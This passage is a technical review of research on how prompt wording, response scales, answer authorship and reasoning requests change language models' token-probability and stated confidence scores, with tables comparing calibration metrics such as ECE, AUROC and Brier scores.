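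Kim and Kang gave each model the one-stage prompt that Tian and colleagues used in 2023, which asks for a short guess and the probability that it is correct. They then kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade (correct or not) fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when reading its token probabilities. In the last two rows below, they started the model's reply with a fixed word, a technique called prefilling. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) uses prefilling to steer a model's first token to a valid option.

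| Scoring context | Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare context | the question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| "Answer:" slot | the question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| "Guess:" slot | the full one-stage prompt, "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

These are averages over the 20 settings. All three rows give scores for the same answers, which the models produced in the "Guess:" slot.

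The context also affects how the token score compares with verbalized confidence. The verbalized probabilities are the same in every row, with an average AUROC of 0.702. They rank answers much better than the token score from the bare context, but somewhat worse than the token score from the "Guess:" slot.

With ECE, the gap between the two methods averaged 0.304 in the bare context, and moving to the "Guess:" slot changed the gap by 0.287 on average. With AUROC, the gap was 0.145 and the change 0.189. The 95% interval of the change excluded zero in 19 of the 20 settings for ECE and 17 for AUROC. The better method became the worse one in 8 settings under each metric, counting only reversals where the gap's interval excludes zero in both contexts. Counting all reversals gives 8 under ECE and 13 under AUROC. Kim and Kang didn't correct the intervals for multiple comparisons, so the size of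 the average change is firmer evidence than the exact number of reversals.

In the bare context, the average token score was below accuracy in 14 of the 15 settings without TruthfulQA, but in the "Guess:" slot it was above accuracy. The same models would look underconfident in the bare context and overconfident in the "Guess:" slot, even though the answers were the same.

This also makes the comparison depend on how strictly answers are graded. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with a reference answer, average accuracy in those 15 settings fell from 0.493 to 0.387. In the bare context, this brought accuracy closer to the token score and further from the stated confidence, so the ECE gap moved by 0.181 in favor of the token score. In the "Guess:" slot, both scores were already too high, so strict grading made both look worse and the gap moved by only 0.005.

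Published comparisons use both kinds of context. Kim and Kang examined twelve studies that compare stated confidence with some score based on probabilities or repeated samples. The studies contain fifteen such methods, and for eleven of them the paper specifies the prompt. Six of the eleven use a prompt that doesn't ask for confidence and five use one that does. Two papers could therefore disagree about which method is better without either having made a mistake. (The review was targeted, so these counts don't show how common each practice is.)

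### Why this is more than a change of scale

Kim and Kang found a higher AUROC in the "Guess:" slot than in the bare context in all 20 settings. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the context must have reordered the answers, not just rescaled their scores.

The two-factor account can explain this if the form factor varies from question to question. Suppose the model's answer to one question is correct and has a choice factor of 0.9, while its answer to another is wrong and has a choice factor of 0.5. The first question tends to get a long explanation, so the form factor is 0.1. The second tends to get a single name, so the form factor is 0.4. Without an instruction, the correct answer scores 0.09 and the wrong one 0.20. If an instruction raises both form factors to 0.95, the scores become 0.86 and 0.48, and the correct answer now scores higher.

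Recalibration confirms that the difference isn't only one of scale. Kim and Kang corrected the scores separately in each context with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve from scores to accuracy that never falls as the score rises. Afterwards, the Brier score was still better in the "Guess:" slot (0.170) than in the bare context (0.196).

They also applied the correction from each context to the scores from the other. This made the Brier score worse in all 20 settings, on average by 0.124 when they took the correction from the "Guess:" slot to the bare context and by 0.149 in the other direction. The resulting Brier score was about 0.32 in both directions, whereas giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. A correction that helps under one prompt can therefore be worse than no confidence method under another. Platt scaling did equally badly in the first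 direction, but in the second it worsened the score by only 0.049.

### Which part of the prompt matters

The one-stage prompt differs from a bare question in several ways. It tells the model to keep the answer short, specifies a layout, asks for a probability and puts "Guess:" before the answer. To separate these elements, Kim and Kang scored the same answers after four versions of the user's message, each with either "Answer:" or "Guess:" at the start of the reply:

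| User's message | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" | Mean score, "Answer:" | Mean score, "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| With an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| One-stage prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full one-stage prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

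The instruction to give only a short guess made the largest difference. When the prompt used "Answer:", adding the instruction raised the AUROC by 0.173 and tripled the average score. It helped every model, though Mistral-7B much less than Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing "Answer:" with "Guess:" raised the AUROC by 0.062 when the prompt contained only the question before it, but had almost no effect when the prompt also included the instruction.

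Where the answer starts seems to matter little. Moving "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the reply changed the ECE gap by only 0.031, while changing the instruction shifted it by 0.175. The effect was small even though the move can also change the answer's first token, which follows a space in one case and not in the other.

When the prompt used "Guess:", asking for a probability raised the average score from 0.663 to 0.732 and left the AUROC almost unchanged, which looks like a simple change of scale. When the prompt used "Answer:", the same request lowered the AUROC by 0.033 and barely changed the average score. The effect of each edit depends on the rest of the prompt, so no single edit accounts for a fixed share of the total change.

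This pattern fits the two-factor account well. An instruction to give only the guess directly affects the form of the reply, and if it pushes the form factor close to 1 for nearly every question, the score mostly reflects the choice. However, Kim and Kang didn't measure the two factors separately, and scores could be higher and more informative under instructions like the original ones for another reason.

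### The prompt that produced the answer

The models in this experiment used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. An answer therefore tends to have a high probability in the context where the model produced it. In the main experiment, the models produced every answer in the "Guess:" slot, so this effect favors that slot over the bare context.

To see how much this matters, Kim and Kang had each model answer the questions again with an instruction to give only a short guess and no request for a probability. The new answer was a different string for about 60% of the questions. They then scored both answers in two contexts:

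| | Answer from the one-stage prompt | Answer from the short-guess instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare context | 0.149 | 0.157 | −0.008 |
| "Guess:" slot | 0.732 | 0.545 | +0.187 |

The two answers scored almost the same in the bare context, which produced neither of them. In the "Guess:" slot, the answer produced there scored clearly higher, and the gap grew to 0.318 on the questions where the two strings differed. With the short-guess instruction as the scoring context, that answer scored 0.121 lower than the other on the same questions.

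The advantage extends to ranking. Scoring the answers from the short-guess instruction gave an AUROC of 0.775 under their own prompt, 0.730 in the "Guess:" slot and 0.573 in the bare context. The "Guess:" slot was still far better than the bare context for answers generated under a different prompt, so selection by greedy decoding probably isn't the whole explanation. However, about 40% of these answers are identical to the originals, so the test isn't quite clean.

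### Larger models, base models and multiple choice

Larger models were no less sensitive. Kim and Kang repeated the main comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and with Ministral-3-14B. Moving from the bare context to the "Guess:" slot changed the ECE gap by an average of 0.306 to 0.359, slightly more than for the smaller models, and the AUROC rose in every setting.

In base models, the effect was about half as large. The ECE gap changed by 0.140 on average, and the AUROC of the token score rose in only 9 of 20 settings. This may be because a base model continues text, and a short answer naturally follows "Question: ... Answer:", whereas instruction tuning teaches models to reply in full sentences. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions and found that tuning consistently raised confidence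 in the answers with little change in accuracy.

The comparison with base models is weaker than it looks, because many of them did not follow the requested layout and Kim and Kang had to discard those replies. They kept only 12% of the questions for Ministral-3-8B and 16% for Llama-3-8B, against more than 90% for the two Qwen models. The remaining questions are those where the model happened to follow the requested layout, which is exactly what should matter if the account is right.

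The effect was also weaker when the models chose among four lettered options on SciQ and MMLU. For four of the five models, the ECE gap changed by at most 0.057, and the better method never switched under AUROC. This fits the two-factor account, since even the simpler prompt in this test told the model to reply with a single letter, and a letter has no synonyms. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, whose gap changed by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. The two-factor account doesn't explain why this model reacted so much more strongly than the others. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's results, raw letter probabilities changed a great deal when the prompt left the form of the reply open, which is another reason not to consider multiple choice safe by itself.

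### Choosing the scoring context

A token score read after a bare question includes the model's uncertainty about the form of the reply, because the question leaves that form open. Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral and that the choice of context should depend on how the score will be used.

If a system scores its own answers to decide which ones to release, the natural context is the prompt that produced them, which also gave the best ranking in both of Kim and Kang's tests. The developer then has to set the release threshold under that same prompt. A threshold of 0.5 would release most answers in the "Guess:" slot, where the average score is 0.732, but very few in the bare context, where it is 0.149.

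Checking an answer from another source is harder. When Kim and Kang scored the reference answer in the "Guess:" slot instead of the model's own answer, the average score fell from 0.732 to 0.273. Even on questions the model had answered correctly, the reference averaged only 0.460, often because it expressed the same meaning in different words. The same threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject many correct answers because the model would have phrased them differently. Asking the model to state its confidence in the supplied answer doesn't avoid the problem, since that number also depends on the answer's wording. Kim and Kang recommend calibrating such a check on answers from the same source as those being checked.

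To test whether a token score is robust to prompting, a researcher needs to hold the answer fixed and vary the context, as in the definition by Xia and colleagues. Kim and Kang's main experiment does this, and the token score fails badly by the usual definition. But their two contexts differ far more than paraphrases would. Only one includes instructions on how to reply, and the model's accuracy might well differ between the two. Their results show how far a token score can move when the instructions change, for short English answers from open models that don't reason first, but not whether it moves as far when a developer rewords an instruction that already fixes the form of the reply.

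## Why does verbalized confidence change with how it is asked for?

A verbalized confidence is text that the model writes. If the prompt asks for a number from 0 to 100 after the model has answered "the anode", the model computes probabilities for "90", "95" and "100" as it does for any other token. The confidence request determines which replies are available. The rest of the prompt can influence which one the model gives, even if it contains nothing about electrodes.

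### The response scale

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) varied only the confidence scale in their prompt. In a single message, they asked the model to answer a question and then give its confidence as an integer, from no confidence at the bottom of the scale to absolute certainty at the top. They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MMLU, TruthfulQA and the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

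On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. No model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct. This is an example of saturation, where nearly all scores crowd at one end of the scale.

To compare scales, Dai and Wang convert every reply to a number between 0 and 1 and call it high if it exceeds a cutoff, such as 0.9. With $H$ for the share of correct answers that get high confidence and $F$ for the share of wrong answers that do, they compute

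$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If a model gives high confidence to 84% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, meta-$d'$ is about 1. If the two shares are equal, it is 0. Dai and Wang then divide by $d'$, which is meant to represent all the information the model has about which answers are right. The result is an efficiency, which would be 1 if the stated confidence lost none of that information. It came out as follows for four of the models:

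| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The 0–20 scale did best for all six models and for a seventh, Llama-3-8B, that Dai and Wang added for this comparison. The gains over the 0–100 scale were statistically significant but modest, between 0.03 and 0.08.

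The cutoff may account for some of these differences. On the 0–20 scale, both 19 and 20 exceed 0.9, but on the 0–10 scale only 10 does. A model that would say 95 out of 100 has to choose between 9 and 10, and if it chooses 9, its confidence no longer counts as high. On the scale from 60 to 100, if the model still says 95, its converted score drops from 0.95 to 0.875, which is below the cutoff. Dai and Wang repeated the analysis with a cutoff of 0.95 but left an analysis without a cutoff to future work.

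Still, the replies show that the models failed to adapt to the narrower range. A model that had adapted would use 80 as its midpoint and spread its replies on either side. But the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered only about 3 points, compared with 12 on the full scale.

The models also overused round numbers on scales where these had no special role. On a scale from 3 to 38, 7 of the 36 available numbers (19%) are multiples of five, but these made up between 58% and 68% of each model's replies. Many replies fell clearly outside the range, including 21% of Qwen3-30B's. Even lowering the top of the usual scale from 100 to 97 reduced efficiency by 0.02 for every model.

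These figures describe each scale as a whole. They don't show how much the confidence in a particular answer changes with the scale, which the definition by Xia and colleagues would require.

### Numbers, labels and bets

A request can also ask for something other than a number. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three formats:

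- an integer from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which they converted to probabilities with a fixed table;
- a bet, in which the model either answers or passes. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 2, and a pass scores 0.

One study tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of 500 questions about facts or mathematics. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.60 as the minimum acceptable Spearman correlation between any two formats. This statistic compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

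All three pairs failed by a wide margin. The correlation was +0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and bets, and +0.247 between labels and bets. A bet has only two possible outcomes, so it can't reproduce a fine ranking, but this doesn't explain correlations this low. If the model passed on half the bets, its choices could have a correlation of up to 0.87 with a scale that had no ties.

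Saturation explains part of the result. The models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, or 87%, which leaves little variation for the other formats to match. But saturation alone can't explain why the models bet against their own numbers. If a model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-2) = 3p - 2,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ exceeds two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should expect to gain 0.7 points by answering. Yet among the replies with a stated confidence of at least 90, the same model passed on 26.8% of the questions when offered the bet.

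Passing was often the better decision. Only 28% of answers were correct on the 842 test questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every kind of confidence score, so always answering would have lost more than a point per question. The error therefore seems to be in the confidence the models stated. However, models this small may also have failed to work out what the scoring rule implied, in which case the bets partly measure how well they do arithmetic.

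A coarse format can also discard useful information. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 16 times and the final answer was chosen by a vote across the samples. Unweighted voting was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three confidence labels raised accuracy to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. The weights themselves may explain some of the gap between labels and scores, because a vote with the lowest label still had a third of the maximum weight, while a vote with a score of 0 had none.

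### Small changes of wording

Rewording a request without changing its format seems to matter much less. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) tested this on commercial models that can search the web. Its two prompts both asked for a number between 0 and 1, but one told the model to rate its confidence in the answer and the other told it to accompany the answer with a confidence score. Across 100 factual questions, the scores from the two prompts had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without web search, and 0.84 and 0.86 with it.

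At first sight, this contradicts the results for Qwen2.5, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Ghosh and colleagues | Kale |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | number, label or bet | a few words |
| Possible replies | different in each format | 0 to 1 both times |
| Models | five Qwen2.5 models, up to 7 billion parameters | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Questions | six sets of 500 | 100 |
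| Statistic | Spearman (ranks) | Pearson (values) |
| Correlation | −0.07 to 0.25 | 0.84 to 0.88 |

How stable confidence scores appear across wordings can depend heavily on the statistic used. Suppose the same ten of 100 answers get a confidence of 0.2 under both wordings, while the other 90 get scores between 0.9 and 1.0 that are unrelated across the two wordings. The Pearson correlation would be about 0.99, because the gap between the two groups dominates it. The Spearman correlation would be about 0.27, because most of the ranking is random. A high Pearson correlation can therefore mean only that the model gives low confidence to the same few questions each time. It also wouldn't reveal a wording that raised every score by the same amount.

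A correlation of 0.85 on 100 questions is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.78 to 0.90. Some of Kale's other figures for these two models are inconsistent with each other. Kale reports that GPT-5 without web search answered 75.5% of 783 questions correctly, but the counts of right and wrong answers elsewhere in the paper allow an accuracy of at most 47%. This discrepancy doesn't directly affect the correlations, but it is a reason to replicate them.

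Dai and Wang ran a small test of prompt wording with GPT-5.2 on MMLU. Telling the model to act as a calibrated forecaster barely changed its efficiency, and reversing the labels at the ends of the scale lowered it slightly. With either change, efficiency was still 0.03 higher on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale.

A change of a few words probably matters less than a change of format, at least for strong models. But no experiment here varies the format for GPT-5 or varies only the wording for the small Qwen models, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from differences between the models. In 2023, researchers also found a large effect from moving the request to a second message, which left the wording almost intact.

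### Whose answer is it?

When the confidence request comes in a second message, the model's answer normally appears in the conversation as its own reply, but it could also appear in the user's message as a proposed answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the two arrangements on MMLU. The researchers supplied the answer themselves, placing each of the four options in turn either in the model's reply or in the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct.

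Confidence in an option was higher when it appeared as the model's own answer. Averaged over six open models, the difference was 18 percentage points when the model replied with a percentage, 27 points when it chose from seven labels, and 16 points for P(True). GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 11, 22 and 8 points respectively.

The difference varies widely around these averages. When the models gave percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3-30B but only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. On GSM8K, it was less than one point for Qwen3-30B. The model and the type of question therefore matter as much as the apparent author.

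The prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer. One asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and they introduce the question differently. The experiment shows the combined effect of these differences, and the pronoun might contribute to it.

The model hadn't chosen the options that were presented as its own answers, and three of the four were wrong. On average, its confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when they appeared as its own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. If the model had chosen an option itself, some of the increase could be justified, because the choice would be evidence that it rated that option highest, and this could support more confidence than a user's suggestion would. The researchers offer a similar explanation, that the model treats its own process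 for generating answers as reliable.

If exactly one option is right, these totals should be 100%. A model that treats authorship as evidence could reasonably exceed 100%, because each of the four prompts then contains different evidence. But to reach 315%, it would have to trust its own choices far too much.

Calibration improved when the answer came from the user. When confidence was given as a percentage, the ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.43 and the Brier score from 0.55 to 0.35. But only a quarter of the options are correct, so anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will tend to improve both measures. Giving every option a confidence of 25% would have produced a better Brier score, 0.19. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model judged the answers any better.

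Kim and Kang also supplied answers to their five open models without saying who had written them. They used the one-stage prompt, put an answer after "Guess:", and let the model write only the probability. When the supplied answer was the one the model had originally given, the model's confidence changed by at most 0.022 on average in any setting, so the procedure itself has little effect.

They then replaced the model's answer with others. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, they supplied two correct forms and compared the confidence each received. On all four datasets, they compared confidence in the reference answer with confidence in a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Confidence depended on how the correct answer was written, and it barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. It also tended to be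 higher for the model's own wrong answers.

Some of these results are more damaging than others. A model that believes a wrong answer should be more confident in it than in the right one, and a model that can't tell which of two answers is right should give them similar scores. It is harder to justify confidence that changes with the form of a correct answer, since both forms make the same claim.

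### Remarks before the task

Users often add comments that have nothing to do with the question. Zhang and colleagues put such remarks at the start of prompts to Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B. Some remarks criticized the model, for instance by saying it knew nothing about logic or mathematics, some praised it, for instance as a genius, and others were irrelevant, such as a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The models answered eight sets of classification questions and gave their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10.

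| Remark | Mean stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with the probability of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Critical | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approving | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

All three kinds of remark raised the average by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The evidence is strongest for approval ($p = 0.001$). The increases after critical and irrelevant remarks ($p = 0.028$ and $p = 0.021$) would not remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

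Critical and irrelevant remarks raised confidence by almost the same amount, which suggests that much of the increase comes from having extra text in the prompt at all. Criticism should have lowered confidence if the models had treated it as evidence about their ability. Approval raised confidence a little more than irrelevant remarks did, so tone may add something, but the difference is small and Zhang and colleagues don't report a test of it.

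The last column shows a larger change. Without a remark, stated confidence was already only weakly correlated with the probability that the model gave to its chosen option, and the correlation fell by between a third and a half when a remark preceded the task. The two kinds of score therefore responded differently to the same text, though stated confidence did not necessarily become less accurate, because option probabilities can be badly calibrated too. Asking the model to report a confidence that reflected its own final probabilities gave a correlation of 0.22, not significantly different from the original 0.27.

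The remarks came before both the answer and the confidence score, so they could also have changed which option the model chose. One could isolate their effect on confidence by keeping the answer fixed and adding the remark after it.

### Habits learned in training

The simplest explanation for these effects is that the model has learned how people write about confidence, which only partly connects the number to the chance of being right. People like round numbers and rarely say they are 37% sure. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues suggested that models might be overconfident because they imitate how people express certainty.

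The preference for multiples of five fits this explanation, and Dai and Wang attribute it to how often such numbers occur in the training text. Their experiments show that the preference persists when the scale changes, but not where it comes from. Establishing that would require changing the training text, or at least examining it.

The evidence is stronger for instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also compares the stated confidence of base and tuned models on the same four-option test. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models. For the tuned models, it was 0.55 with the same kind of prompt and no chat template, and 0.61 with the template. Each tuned model was trained from the base model it is compared with, so the further training must have caused the increase from 0.39 to 0.55. Zhang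 and colleagues found a similar difference on their classification questions, where the ECE of stated confidence was 0.19 for base models and 0.29 for tuned ones.

This is causal evidence about the training as a whole, but it doesn't show which part is responsible. One candidate is the reward model, a second model that grades responses during training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give higher grades to responses that express high confidence, whether or not those responses are correct. A model trained on such grades would learn to express high confidence.

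Training can explain why verbalized confidence scores are high and round. It is less clear how training explains the effect of a toaster, or why one model is so much more sensitive than another to the apparent author of an answer. The base models were already badly calibrated, and tuning made their calibration worse.

### Does the number depend on the answer?

A second explanation is that the model makes little use of its answer when it writes the confidence score. If so, details of the request would have more influence, because little else would determine the score. Kim and Kang cite a finding by Seo and colleagues (2026) that a model's stated confidence can be largely independent of its answer.

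Kim and Kang's experiment with supplied answers provides causal evidence that the link between the answer and the stated confidence is weak, since it changes the answer but keeps the question and the request the same. However, when the same models rated their own answers, their stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70, so it contained information about which answers were right.

Both results make sense if the stated confidence mostly reflects the question. A model may have learned that it usually gets questions about famous capitals right and questions about obscure films wrong, and state its confidence accordingly, whatever answer it has given. Such a score would help distinguish right answers from wrong ones across a set of questions, but not between two answers to the same question. The simulated method that considered only the difficulty of the question showed this pattern.

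This interpretation goes somewhat further than the evidence. The experiment's wrong answers were designed to be plausible, and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters may not know enough to reject them. A clearer test would use only questions that the model reliably answers correctly, and compare its confidence in the right answer with its confidence in a wrong one. If the scores were still close, a lack of knowledge would no longer explain it.

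### Do models have a better signal than they report?

Verbalized confidence could also be poor because the stated number leaves out useful information the model has about its own reliability. Alves and Vermeersch's small probe, for example, separated right answers from wrong ones far better than verbalized confidence did. Zhang and colleagues describe verbalized confidence as a lossy channel because many different internal states lead to the same reply, such as 9 out of 10.

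Zhang and colleagues' evidence for this is correlational. In a regression on 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, stated confidence followed the model's option probabilities more closely where the stated scores were more spread out. But a wider spread also went with a larger average gap between stated confidence and option probability. They caution that they haven't shown that increasing the spread would improve anything.

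A model's behavior can be more informative than its stated confidence. In Kale's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 could choose whether to search the web for each of 783 questions. It answered 102 without searching and got 79% of them right. It searched for the other 681, of which it had got only 36% right when the search tool was switched off. Its decision to search therefore separated questions it was likely to get right on its own from those it was likely to get wrong. Haiku is the only one of the four models whose reported accuracy on these questions matches its counts of right and wrong answers.

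Haiku's stated confidence was informative too. Without web search, its Brier score was 0.17, better than the 0.24 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 0.41, its overall accuracy. The stated confidence and the decision could both depend on the same internal signal, or the model could be responding separately to obvious features of the question, such as how obscure the person is.

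A serious alternative is that a model might decide when to search or pass from obvious features of the question, without assessing what it actually knows. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, from activations before the model had written anything, whether its sampled answers to a question would disagree. On factual questions, the probes first clearly beat chance at a very early layer, but at that layer a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well in 9 of 11 cases.

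The experiments described here change the prompt or the answer, or compare models before and after tuning. They show that the scale, the supplied answer and the tuning affect stated confidence, but not which computation inside the model produces the number. To show that a model uses an internal confidence signal, a researcher would have to change that signal directly, keep the question fixed, and see whether the decision changes. Researchers could test why the stated number is too high in the same way, by altering the activations that seem to raise it and checking whether it falls while the answer stays the same.

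## What happens to confidence when the prompt asks for reasoning, gives examples or requests several guesses?

A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning can raise accuracy by 50 percentage points, and confidence should then rise too. Worked examples and requests for several guesses also change how the model produces its answer, so a change in confidence scores isn't necessarily a failure. One has to check whether confidence changed in line with accuracy, stayed the same, or changed independently of accuracy.

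Many papers report accuracy and ECE but not the average confidence, which one can estimate from the other two. When one averages over all bins, gaps in opposite directions cancel, so the overall gap can't exceed the ECE:

$$|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}| \le \text{ECE}$$

If a score is overconfident in every bin, the gaps between confidence and accuracy don't cancel out, so the mean confidence equals the accuracy plus the ECE. Otherwise, the mean confidence is at most that sum.

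### Reasoning settles the answer before the token score is read

A model that reasons in writing has usually reached its conclusion before it writes the final answer. Once the text contains "so 35 apples are left", the token "35" is almost certain to follow "Answer:". The token score then mostly measures how likely the model is to repeat its conclusion.

With $z$ for the written reasoning, the probability that the model ends up at answer $a$ to question $q$ is

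$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, z).$$

Suppose 60% of the model's attempts at a word problem end in "35" and 40% end in "42", and after each attempt the model assigns that attempt's answer a probability of 0.99. The token score is then 0.99 for whichever answer the model reaches, because it is computed after one particular attempt $z$. Summing over all attempts, weighted by their probability, gives about 0.60 for "35" and 0.40 for "42". Sampling agreement estimates this sum, because each sample contains a new attempt.

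In 2023, Xiong and colleagues measured token scores for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, under one prompt that asked for several guesses and another that asked for reasoning. One of the scores used only the tokens of the final answer, such as "35". On professional law questions, accuracy was 45% under both prompts, but this score's ECE was 0.43 with several guesses and 0.52 with reasoning. If the score was overconfident throughout, its average was about 0.88 with several guesses and 0.97 with reasoning. On the grade-school mathematics of GSM8K, accuracy was 12% with several guesses and 52% with reasoning, but the average score also rose, from at most 0.47 to about 0.97 on the same assumption, so it remained badly overconfident.

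Its ranking also tended to be worse with reasoning, with a lower AUROC on four of the five question sets, including a fall from 0.69 to 0.58 on GSM8K. One would expect this if nearly every answer scored close to 1. But the two prompts produced different answers, so the result doesn't show that reasoning reordered the scores of the same answers.

Including the reasoning in the score creates the opposite problem. Xiong and colleagues also multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, so the long reasoning pushed the score close to zero. On GSM8K, this score had an ECE of 0.523, equal to the accuracy, as it would be if every answer scored zero. A paper that reports a token score after reasoning therefore has to specify which tokens it used.

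Measuring agreement between sampled answers avoids both problems. Xiong and colleagues took five reasoned answers from GPT-3.5 to each question and compared the agreement between them with the confidence the model stated after a single attempt. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.93 for agreement and 0.55 for stated confidence. The averages over five question sets were 0.73 and 0.56. The advantage almost disappeared on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts, where the figures were 0.61 and 0.60. The comparison didn't include prompts without reasoning, so it doesn't show how much agreement changes when a prompt asks for reasoning.

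### Stated confidence barely moved in 2023

A model that reasons before stating its confidence could in principle detect a weak step and report a lower number. GPT-3.5 seems to have done little of this. The table gives its accuracy under three of the prompts Xiong and colleagues tried, along with the sum of accuracy and ECE, which estimates the average stated confidence. All figures are percentages.

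| | Plain: accuracy | Plain: sum | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: sum | Several guesses: accuracy | Several guesses: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28 | 94 | 80 | 90 | 23 | 42 |
| Dates | 47 | 95 | 73 | 96 | 33 | 59 |
| StrategyQA | 66 | 92 | 68 | 90 | 61 | 75 |
| Professional law | 46 | 90 | 52 | 89 | 42 | 59 |
| Business ethics | 67 | 90 | 61 | 91 | 67 | 79 |

Asking for reasoning changed the confidence estimate by no more than 4 points on any question set, although accuracy rose by 52 points on GSM8K and fell by 6 on business ethics. This is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' finding that the stated numbers stayed between 80% and 100%. On GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10 because accuracy rose closer to the already high confidence estimate, but AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55.

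In an extreme case, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of the GSM8K questions correctly when asked to reason, and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, but its confidence contained no information about which answers were wrong.

Another of their prompts asked for a confidence in each step of the reasoning and multiplied the results. If every step gets 0.95, a three-step answer scores 0.86 and a six-step answer scores 0.74, so the same solution can get a different score because the prompt asked for a finer breakdown. Compared with ordinary reasoning, this method raised GPT-3.5's ECE on GSM8K from 0.10 to 0.22 and lowered it on professional law from 0.37 to 0.27.

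### Several guesses lower the number

If a prompt requests several guesses with a probability for each, and only one guess can be right, the probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 100%, so a first guess at 90% leaves at most 10% for the rest. When models rated each option in a separate prompt, the probabilities added up to far more than 100%. When a model lists its guesses together, the earlier numbers are part of its input as it writes the later ones.

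The last two columns of the table show the effect. On GSM8K, average confidence with several guesses was at most 42%, a limit that doesn't depend on any assumption about overconfidence. Accuracy was no higher than under the plain prompt on any question set. Confidence changed much more than accuracy here.

Asking for alternatives reduced GPT-3.5's ECE on all five question sets, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, is a better test of whether the model judged its answers more carefully. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.73 on business ethics and by 0.08 or 0.09 on StrategyQA and professional law, but fell from 0.65 to 0.59 on GSM8K. The request therefore seems to have added some information on most of the question sets, but not on GSM8K, where the model needed to calculate.

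Asking for several guesses could also lower confidence too far. If a question has only one plausible answer, the model must invent the others, and any probability it gives them reduces what is left for the right one. A well-calibrated model might then become underconfident. Still, a second guess narrowed the gap that Tian and colleagues found between one-stage and two-stage requests, so extra guesses may improve robustness even when they reduce accuracy somewhat.

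### Worked examples

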